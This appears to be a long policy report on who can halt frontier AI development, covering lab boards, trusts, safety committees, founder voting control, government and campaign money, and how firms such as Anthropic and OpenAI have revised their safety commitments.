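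The Trust has also been slow to use its powers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority of the board. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, noted that one of those directors, Jay Kreps, left the following month. Kingston also thought Anthropic had probably counted Daniela Amodei, its president and a founder, among the Trust's appointees. If so, the Trust's majority that spring depended on an executive it was supposed to oversee.

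Four of the five trustee seats are filled. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national-security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October. Before Stubbs arrived, Kingston worried that nobody on the Trust specialised in keeping AI under human control. Bernanke had endorsed a book warning that superhuman AI could kill everyone, so the trustees were not necessarily complacent. But they would find it hard to judge a technical warning if the company's own researchers disagreed about it.

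The board has a separate safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* also reports that Anthropic has put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the committee that handles board nominations and corporate governance. Stock-exchange rules would normally exclude her by requiring independent directors there, but they exempt companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because the Trust, which is meant to check the founders, has power over the board.

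### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider more than profit. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it may therefore delay or abandon profitable opportunities.

The duty permits a halt much more clearly than it requires one. Under Delaware law, directors generally satisfy it if they make an informed decision, without a conflict of interest, that some person of sound judgement would approve. A board that continued a risky training run could argue that falling behind would also harm the company's mission.

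Few people could challenge that judgement in court. Members of the public can't sue to enforce the balancing duty, even if the company's models might harm them. Shareholders can if their stake is large enough, and at a listed company $2 million of stock qualifies. That is a small sum for an institution that owns Anthropic shares, but shareholders rarely sue to make their company earn less. The status therefore does little to restrain a reckless board.

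### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty. In October 2025 the company reorganised its business as OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation under a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received about 26 per cent of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft, but it can appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say because they oversee charities and their assets. Kathleen Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California agreed not to oppose the reorganisation after OpenAI accepted a set of conditions. The main ones on safety were:

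- On safety and security matters, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' profits.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's. He may attend the company's board meetings and see its safety information.
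- Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, must have no seat on OpenAI Group's board.
- OpenAI must tell the Delaware attorney general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

On paper, this committee is the strongest internal check at any of the five developers, because it can block a release that the chief executive wants. But the published condition covers releases and doesn't mention training runs. The committee might slow a run by using its power to require safeguards, but OpenAI could dispute that use of the power.

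The Foundation is also closely tied to the company through its directors. When the reorganisation took effect, Altman and every other Foundation director except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. If the committee blocked an important release, OpenAI Group could appeal informally to the Foundation's directors. They could replace the committee's members, although doing so to get around the conditions would give the attorneys general reason to intervene.

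OpenAI's arrangement is closer to a binding commitment than Anthropic's Trust because officials outside the company can go to court over it. They can insist that the committee keeps its power to halt a release, but they can't make the committee use it.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board had tested its formal power once before, under an earlier structure. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's charity dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They also removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman, and he resigned from the company. The directors said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but they gave no examples.

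They had the legal right to do this, and Microsoft, which had no seat on the board, could not vote against it. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, yet it learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

By Monday, Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman jobs leading a new AI laboratory. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless Altman returned and the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted against Altman, signed it too. Many employees also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion.

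Altman was back by Wednesday. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board, and Microsoft soon received a non-voting observer seat.

The board had the authority to dismiss Altman but could not keep the staff, and without them it would have controlled little beyond the company's name and model weights. Microsoft had no formal power over the decision, but it could hire the employees and give them chips. The directors might have fared better if they had explained their decision. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, a former director, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

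These events are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a board halted a dangerous model. More employees might support directors who showed them a frightening test result, and postponing a launch is easier to accept than dismissing a popular chief executive. But a board that wants to stop something over the chief executive's objection may have to dismiss him, and it would then depend on the same employees.

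In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with their leader against directors they barely knew, and they defeated the board by threatening to resign. Anthropic's founders and employees could make the same threat, and together they also have the votes to overrule the Trust.

### Founder control at Meta, Google and SpaceX

Most of Zuckerberg's shares in Meta carry ten votes each, so he held about 61 per cent of the votes in 2025 while owning a much smaller part of the company. He can order a halt at any of Meta's AI laboratories, and nobody inside the company can reliably overrule him. The directors could dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace them. Outside shareholders have repeatedly supported proposals to give every share one vote, but his votes have defeated the proposals.

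In October 2026 Meta announced that it would give its shareholders new non-voting Class C shares, which a founder can sell or give away without losing control. A shareholder challenged the plan in court within a week, but The Legal 500 expects Meta to have a better chance than Cloudflare, an internet company whose founders tried to add extra control years after it listed its shares. Zuckerberg, by contrast, already has his votes under Meta's charter.

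Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, Alphabet's chief executive Sundar Pichai can overrule him, and Alphabet's board can dismiss Pichai. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, no longer run Alphabet but held just over half of its votes in 2025. Together they could support a pause against the wishes of every other shareholder, or replace a board that insisted on one. They would have to agree, because neither has a majority alone.

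Musk controls most of the votes at SpaceX and runs the company, so he has about as much personal authority over xAI as Zuckerberg has over Meta's laboratories. xAI was once a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024. SpaceX's other shareholders could sue if they thought Musk was neglecting their interests, but they could not vote him out.

### A name, a date, a number and a tested stop

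A chart of who elects whom does not show whether anyone would act. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to answer three questions in public: who inside the organisation can say no, and who is accountable for saying yes; who outside it checks the decision, and what they can do if they disagree; and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it.

They accept an answer only if it meets four requirements. It must name a person, because a committee or a job title makes it easy for everyone to avoid responsibility. It must give the date the arrangement took effect. It must include a number that others can measure, such as how many decisions were challenged and how many changed as a result. And it must describe a stop that has been used or tested under independent observation, or say that there has been none. They care more about how many decisions changed after a challenge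 than about how many stops there were, because a good objection can prevent the need for a stop.

OpenAI comes closest on the first two. It has named Kolter as chair of a committee that can halt releases, and the attorneys general's conditions date from October 2025. But the committee decides as a group, so naming Kolter may not satisfy a test that excludes committees. There seems to be no published count of the releases it has challenged, and no public case of it stopping one that Altman wanted.

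Anthropic has named its directors, trustees and founders, and according to the prospectus, its new share structure takes effect when it lists. Anthropic's safety policy created the post of responsible scaling officer, who helped decide whether a model was safe enough to release. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, is one of the seven founders, so he also has a vote in Founder LLC. Anthropic does not appear to have published how often anyone challenged a release or changed a decision.

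Google DeepMind has described two internal safety councils and named the people who lead them, but it has not said clearly whether either could stop a launch that Pichai wanted. Meta's 2025 safety framework leaves the decision to senior leaders without naming any. xAI's framework from the same year said that the company intended to designate "risk owners". Outsiders can guess that Zuckerberg would decide at Meta and Musk at xAI, but neither company has published a record that would show whether anyone had warned them before they decided.

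The fourth requirement is the hardest to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work voluntarily in 2026, and each withheld a model from the public because of pressure from Washington, so both have shown they can carry out some kinds of stop. But none of these events is known to have tested whether a director, trustee or committee could stop work that the chief executive wanted to continue.

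Rosenbacke and colleagues add that the person who challenges a decision should not depend on its outcome for pay or promotion. None of the five developers meets this condition easily, because employees and founders usually own shares or options. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake, which is an advantage, but they can act only through the directors. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare their ideal to Toyota's factories, where any worker may pull a cord to stop the production line without fear of punishment. No frontier developer is known to give its engineers the same right to stop a training run.

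### Does founder control protect caution?

One argument for founder control is that it can protect a pause from shareholders. A company that pauses may lose sales, and shareholders with enough votes could replace its directors with people who promise to start again. Anthropic's shareholders can't do that while the founders and the Trust hold their special shares. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* notes that the structure also makes an unwanted merger or takeover harder. The founders may be less tempted than most owners to put profit first, since each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. According to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away 98 per cent and still have a say over the Class F vote.

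Investors don't seem to demand much in return for giving up control. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that technology companies with several share classes outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The figures suggest that a founder can keep control and still raise money from the public. They don't show that founder control improves results, because investors may have accepted it at companies that were already the most promising.

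But founder control protects whatever the founders want, which may not be caution. Four of Anthropic's founders can normally direct the Class F vote, and Zuckerberg and Musk can each control their company's shareholder vote alone. A founder who becomes overconfident, tired or afraid of losing to a rival cannot lose power in an ordinary shareholder vote. Anthropic's prospectus warns that the interests of the founders and the Trust may differ from those of other shareholders.

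The protection also covers only pressure from shareholders. Anthropic's founders still have to compete for customers and pay for the computing power they have ordered. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone, except by giving outside evaluators permanent access, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to build better AI. He thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. A prospectus has to reassure investors, so it may understate what the founders would do in an emergency. But the founders had already arranged to keep their majority when they wrote it, so shareholders had little power to punish them for promising more.

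If the founders want a halt, their control probably helps considerably. Amodei could order a pause knowing that hostile investors could not remove him, and the company could sustain it for months as long as the Trust's directors agreed. If the founders oppose a halt, Anthropic's Trust and OpenAI's committee are the only internal bodies at the five developers with a published power to act against them. The Trust would have to persuade its own directors and then survive a vote by the founders and employees, while OpenAI's committee would need the support of a Foundation board that includes Altman.

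## What do governments get from the labs and their backers, and what do they give in return?

Besides regulating frontier developers, the US government buys their models, counts on their spending for economic growth and offers them help that nobody else can provide. The more it gains from these dealings, the more it stands to lose from a halt.

### What each side receives

In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to get their models for military work. The government also gets help with cybersecurity. Anthropic (2026) says Claude Mythos Preview, which it first shared only with selected network defenders, found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

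Investment is the benefit politicians can most easily show to voters. Investor.bg's *Докато се бори с конкуренцията от OpenAI* reports that Trump announced Stargate, a data-centre plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, on 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office. He could take credit for billions of dollars of American construction, and OpenAI gained official standing as a White House partner. Officials also want to stay ahead of China. Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said in October 2025 that China was the only country with the talent, resources and technical expertise to beat the United States in AI.

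The government pays fairly little for AI. Government contracts provide less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Developers and their cloud suppliers probably value help with land and electricity more than these payments. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres. States compete for these data centres by offering tax breaks. Ohio gave data centres $2.5 billion in tax breaks between 2017 and 2024, and a 2015 Texas law gives the largest ones tax breaks for 20 years, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*.

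Sometimes the two sides bargain openly. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue from those sales.

Many AI companies and investors also want the federal government to override state AI laws, which are often stricter than its own. In 2025 a group of Republican senators proposed a moratorium on such laws after a last-minute lobbying push, according to The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026). The Senate rejected it 99 to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a federal law that would override them, but Congress has not passed one.

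Neither side could enforce most of this in court. Nvidia would struggle to sue if Trump changed his mind about China, and Trump cannot make OpenAI build a data centre just because he announced it. Except where there are contracts, the exchange lasts only while both sides gain from it.

### Why a government might hold itself back

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that governments treat business leniently even when nobody bribes or threatens them. In a market economy, companies decide how much to invest and how many people to employ. Officials can forbid a company to do something, but they generally can't order it to build a factory, so they have to make building attractive. Voters blame them if companies stop investing and jobs disappear. Officials therefore avoid policies that might discourage investment, often before anyone lobbies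 them.

In *The Market as Prison* (1982), Lindblom added that the punishment for ignoring business is automatic. Suppose a government announces a limit on AI training, and a cloud company postpones a data centre because it expects fewer customers. Builders lose work, the company's shares fall, and the government takes the blame, even though the company wasn't trying to punish anyone.

The US economy now seems to depend heavily on AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* says roughly 40 per cent of the stock market is "tied to the AI narrative". Axios doesn't explain the estimate, which probably includes companies such as Microsoft that earn much of their money in other ways. But if shares worth 40 per cent of the market fell by a quarter, the whole market would lose a tenth of its value even if no other shares fell.

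Axios also reports that a record third of American wealth depends on the same shares, but that figure more likely refers to shares of every kind. If 40 per cent of the market made up a third of the country's wealth, all shares together would make up more than 80 per cent of it, leaving implausibly little for houses and everything else.

Trump has behaved much as Lindblom would expect. In late September 2026, as calls for a slowdown grew, he said the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press. He had a clear political reason to refuse. Birnbaum and Allison's *Data centres to deepfakes* describes the coming midterm elections as a verdict on his handling of the economy, especially his bet that AI would drive growth. But other explanations fit about as well. If he fears that China will overtake the United States, or simply thinks AI is good for the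 country, he would refuse to slow down whatever the stock market did.

The treatment of Anthropic is harder to reconcile with Lindblom's argument. In 2026 the same government ordered its agencies to stop using the company's models, labelled it a supply-chain risk and forced its newest model off the market. But officials could do this without much risk to overall investment, because customers who left Claude could go to OpenAI or Google, and somebody would still need the data centres. Lindblom's argument concerns what companies have in common, so it gives little reason to expect that any one of them will be protected.

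Hegseth took a bigger risk when he announced that no military supplier could do business with Anthropic, because Amazon and Google sell to the Pentagon and own large stakes in Anthropic. That counts against Lindblom's argument, although a court blocked the ban before anyone could see how it affected investment. Still, Lindblom's argument suggests that a government will find it much easier to order one developer to withdraw a model than to order an industry-wide halt.

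Officials also need votes, and voters may want less investment. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 43 cities voted to restrict data centres in 2026. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Ohio and Texas, two of the states that had offered tax breaks to attract data centres, elected Democrats who had campaigned on voters' unease about them. People who live near a data centre may pay more for electricity while most of the profit goes elsewhere. Local politicians therefore have less reason than a president to fear losing the investment.

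### Who paid for the campaigns

Two networks spent most of the money aimed specifically at AI policy in the 2026 midterms. Both use super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates.

Leading the Future started in August 2025. It copied the method of the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, which had raised a very large sum and spent some of it against hostile candidates as a warning to other politicians. According to HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), Leading the Future has one affiliate for Democrats, another for Republicans and a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. OpenAI says it is independent of the network. But the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of global policy reportedly helped conceive the network, and that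 the venture capital firm behind much of the network's money owns a large stake in OpenAI.

Public First, the rival network, supports candidates who want stricter rules.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main named backers | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna; the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz | Dario Amodei and other safety advocates; Anthropic funds its nonprofit arm |
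| Position on AI laws | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter safeguards |
| Money raised | $125 million | $80 million by its nonprofit arm |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The fundraising figures come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), which reviewed federal filings before the election. The spending figures and election results come from NDTV Profit, and Public First reported its own spending total. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided when NDTV Profit published its count.

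Half of the nonprofit's $80 million came from Anthropic, which says the group cannot use the money to influence any election. Anthropic didn't mention this limit when it announced the first $20 million in February. According to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*, Anthropic disclosed it only after a newsletter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Until then, many news outlets had assumed Anthropic was paying for campaign advertisements. Transformer thinks the mistake helped Public First, because politicians who believed Anthropic's fortune was behind them had less reason to fear Leading the Future.

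The restriction has less effect than it appears to. A nonprofit of this kind generally has to keep election work below half of its spending. If it spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend nearly as much of other donors' money on elections. Some of the education also looks a lot like campaigning. One advertisement told viewers that New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked them to call him.

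The Brockmans had also given $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's main super PAC. Together with their $25 million for Leading the Future, this would explain the $50 million that Miller and colleagues attribute to them. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, gave $116 million, mostly to Republicans. Meta set up its own super PACs for state elections. Musk spent more than $445 million, far more than both AI networks together, but he has so many political interests that calling this AI money would be misleading.

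Companies spend much less on lobbying. In federal disclosures for 2024, Meta reported spending about $24 million, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied more since then.

### What the money achieved

The table's success rates are poor evidence of influence, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. HR News, citing an analysis by The Intercept, reports that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

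Spending on individual races has had mixed results. In June, Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress. He lost, although Public First spent $15 million to help him. The victory then lost Leading the Future some of its support. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. The investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

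A candidate backed by $877,000 of the network's advertising, apparently Aaron Flint, won a Republican primary in Montana by 30 points. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* lists Flint among the network's candidates who lost in November. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. In Florida the network spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship but came out in favour of state AI regulation.

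Campaign filings show who gave money, how much and when, but not what a politician would have done without it. Donors usually pick people who already agree with them or who are likely to win, so a friendly vote afterwards is weak evidence that the money influenced it. The filings also leave out bills that nervous legislators decided not to introduce, and the crypto industry's method is meant to deter such bills. A vote in the new Congress on overriding state laws would be a better test. If members helped by Leading the Future vote for the bill more often than similar members it ignored, its money probably made some difference.

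Money may do more to block laws than to pass them. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can stop one. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". But in NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to fear those voters more than the industry's money.

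### Officials who came from the industry

Several people who shaped Trump's AI policy had worked in technology or invested in it. Sacks came from the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had worked at Scale AI, which prepares training data for developers. Emil Michael, who negotiated against Anthropic for the Pentagon, had been a senior executive at Uber.

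People also move from government to the companies. Anthropic hired Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly from the Biden administration, as Wilcox (2026) points out in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, a column hostile to the company. Kelly led the US AI Safety Institute when it signed its testing agreement with Anthropic in 2024.

Governments need people who understand AI, and most of those people have worked in the industry. Officials' past jobs show whom they know and perhaps how they think, but do not show that they favoured a former employer. Sacks's argument against slowing AI suited many investors, but he may well have believed it before he took office.

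### How caution can become expensive

Governments can punish companies that annoy them as well as reward those they like. In its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, writes that this could include investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for Anthropic's staff. Anthropic said it expected to keep speaking out anyway.

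Companies put almost every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. SpaceX, for example, warned that it could lose business if its relations with US agencies worsened. Mint finds Anthropic's warning broader because it also covers private customers and partners. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

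The warning deserves more weight than most because Anthropic could cite actions the government had already taken against it. One of its examples is weaker because the Federal Trade Commission is investigating Anthropic as part of an inquiry into the whole industry.

Openness can put a developer at a similar disadvantage. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors regulators had used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny or stricter demands than "less transparent competitors" face. If that is right, a developer that publishes a worrying test result risks scrutiny or demands that a quieter rival avoids. Officials who may need to order a halt depend on such disclosures, because developers usually learn of a danger first.

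The White House's treatment of Anthropic can also change quickly. In September Trump mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel" but also had dinner with him, shortly before Anthropic and five other companies signed the White House Accord. Good relations seem to depend partly on personal dealings between a few people, so a developer can hardly predict how badly a cautious decision will hurt it.

### Do the big labs want rules that shut out rivals?

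Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said were hurting startups, as The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports. He was responding to an essay about the dangers of AI by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder.

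The economic reasoning behind the charge is sound. Suppose a law required every developer to pay $20 million a year for outside testing. That would be 4 per cent of annual revenue for a company with sales of $500 million, but about 0.03 per cent for Anthropic at its third-quarter pace. A large company might welcome the law because it would hurt smaller competitors more.

Anthropic replied that the law it had supported was written to avoid harming startups. Amodei said he preferred a single federal standard but could not wait for Congress, so the company backed SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety procedures. Its main duties do not apply to companies with annual revenue below $500 million, which is a good answer to the complaint about startups. Anthropic also told investors that the regulation it wants could raise its own costs and slow its growth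 relative to competitors. Reed Albergotti, a technology editor with long experience of corporate spin, thinks Clark and Amodei mean what they say (Albergotti 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*).

But a sincere belief can also be profitable. Wilcox's case is stronger on chips and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China, and measures to stop competitors from training their models on the outputs of American models. Both would probably slow Chinese developers, whose cheap open-weight models compete with Claude. Anthropic defends these policies on national-security grounds, and many officials agree. The commercial benefit doesn't show that the argument is wrong, but it is a reason to want evidence from someone with less to gain.

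OpenAI would also benefit from the rules it prefers. It wants the federal government alone to regulate AI, which would spare it the stricter laws of California and New York. If Congress overrode those laws without passing strong rules of its own, all large developers, including those that asked for more obligations, would have fewer.

Lansing, whose complaint is almost the opposite of Sacks's, thinks Anthropic supports regulation as long as it can keep the rules mild. She contrasts its support for SB 53 with its opposition to SB 1047, a tougher California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. After SB 1047 was amended, however, Anthropic told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Lansing also cites a Politico report from October 2026 that Anthropic was quietly promoting its own bill in Congress. That bill would let the government block the release of a model that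 posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. Anthropic's public proposals set a lower bar, a "serious risk of catastrophic harm". Under the reported bill, the government could probably not have kept Fable 5 off the market in June, because nobody had claimed that its jailbreak posed an imminent risk of killing anyone.

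## Do the labs' safety commitments bind them?

A frontier developer can usually rewrite or drop its safety commitments without an outsider's consent. Authorities can punish a developer for breaking some promises, but they have much less power if it withdraws the promise first. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits have asked judges to restrict the development of stronger models, and all of these cases are still pending.

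### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies. Anthropic's policy matched dangerous abilities with safeguards. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, under which Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not build its safeguards fast enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the company dropped the pause promise, still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

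Anthropic's safety policy always let the company loosen its limits in some circumstances. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how those circumstances expanded. At first they were limited to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a competitor had reached, or was about to reach, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. That could easily happen in a competitive industry, so the pledge was weakest where keeping it would have put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

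The policy did affect what Anthropic built. In May 2025 the company activated its third tier of safeguards, which it says the policy pushed it to develop. These include classifiers that block requests about chemical and biological weapons. But Anthropic also changed details of the policy that had become awkward. After finishing one round of tests three days late, it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, which it said would prevent rushed work. Also in May 2025, it narrowed the range of insiders its security had to protect against. Both changes were small, and Anthropic disclosed them itself.

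Anthropic removed the pause pledge on 24 February 2026. Hegseth gave Amodei an ultimatum about military use the same day, but nothing published connects the two, and the rewrite was so long that Anthropic must have begun it earlier.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, but this did not prove they were dangerous, and longer laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they ended. Some of the higher safeguards seemed impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national-security agencies. The US government had also shifted its focus towards competitiveness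 and growth.

Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. This is a good reason to doubt that a lone pause would achieve much. But the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards in that situation, so the argument doesn't explain why it needed to drop the pledge before the situation arose. Williams and Freund also point out that a pause by a leading developer would have credibly signaled that the danger was serious, and might have persuaded others to act.

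Their better defence of the change is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could oblige the company to take very expensive measures or stop. This incentive could matter in cases like that of Claude Opus 4.6. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that it was becoming harder to rule this out confidently. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one. Critics can reasonably say that Anthropic raised the threshold as its models approached it, though Anthropic can reply that a threshold does little good if nobody can measure whether a model has crossed it.

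The two sides also disagree about what Anthropic had promised. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defends the rewrite, which he led at Anthropic. He says the company could always revise the policy and had said so, but he concedes that it was "easy to get the impression" of a firm commitment. A commenter on the LessWrong version replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to account. This is one person's recollection, but it is specific, and Karnofsky's concession makes it more plausible. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable.

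Karnofsky is right in legal terms, since the board could cancel the pledge and nobody outside had a right to object. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, and they ended up preferring an honest policy to one that Anthropic would not follow. Still, the change removed something useful. The public would easily have noticed Anthropic breaking a clear pledge, but a long report that justifies going ahead will attract much less attention.

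In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still makes a narrower promise. It will delay development and release if it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI seems likely to double the pace of AI progress. The delay would last until Anthropic had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The promise therefore fails the test of staying power by design. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

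Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust has more power when Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because other companies' models already pose similar risks, since both the board and the Trust must then approve the risk report. This gives the Trust something close to a veto, but the board could remove it by changing the policy again.

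### What the other developers promise

The table compares the main clause on stopping in each developer's policy. The dates matter because companies revise these documents often.

| Developer and version | What would trigger a stop | What would stop | Main way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A highly capable model, a clear lead and no strong safety argument | Development and release | The company no longer believes it has a significant lead |
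| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model with "Critical" abilities and no adequate safeguards | Further development | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system |
| Google, September 2025 | A model with a listed dangerous ability and no accepted safety case | Release | Google decides whether the case is good enough |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe, with no way to reduce the risk | Development | The same help is available elsewhere |
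| xAI, August 2025 | A running system that makes a catastrophe materially more likely | The running system, temporarily | xAI judges the risk and when to restart |

OpenAI and Meta have the strongest written commitments, because they describe stopping development even if they have no lead over their rivals. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capabilities, and during development for models with "Critical" ones. OpenAI's management makes the decisions, with advice from an internal group.

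OpenAI's exception for rivals has conditions. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the company as saying it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions would make it harder for OpenAI to loosen its requirements quietly, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them.

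Meta's exception is less obvious, because Meta commits to stop only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe and so could continue if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model. xAI's clause covers systems that are already running, so it provides for withdrawing them but not for stopping training.

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria that drew on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. For committing to pause if they could not control the risk, four companies scored 50 per cent and the other eight scored 25 per cent or less. Most policies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing, and did not make clear who would make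 the final decision.

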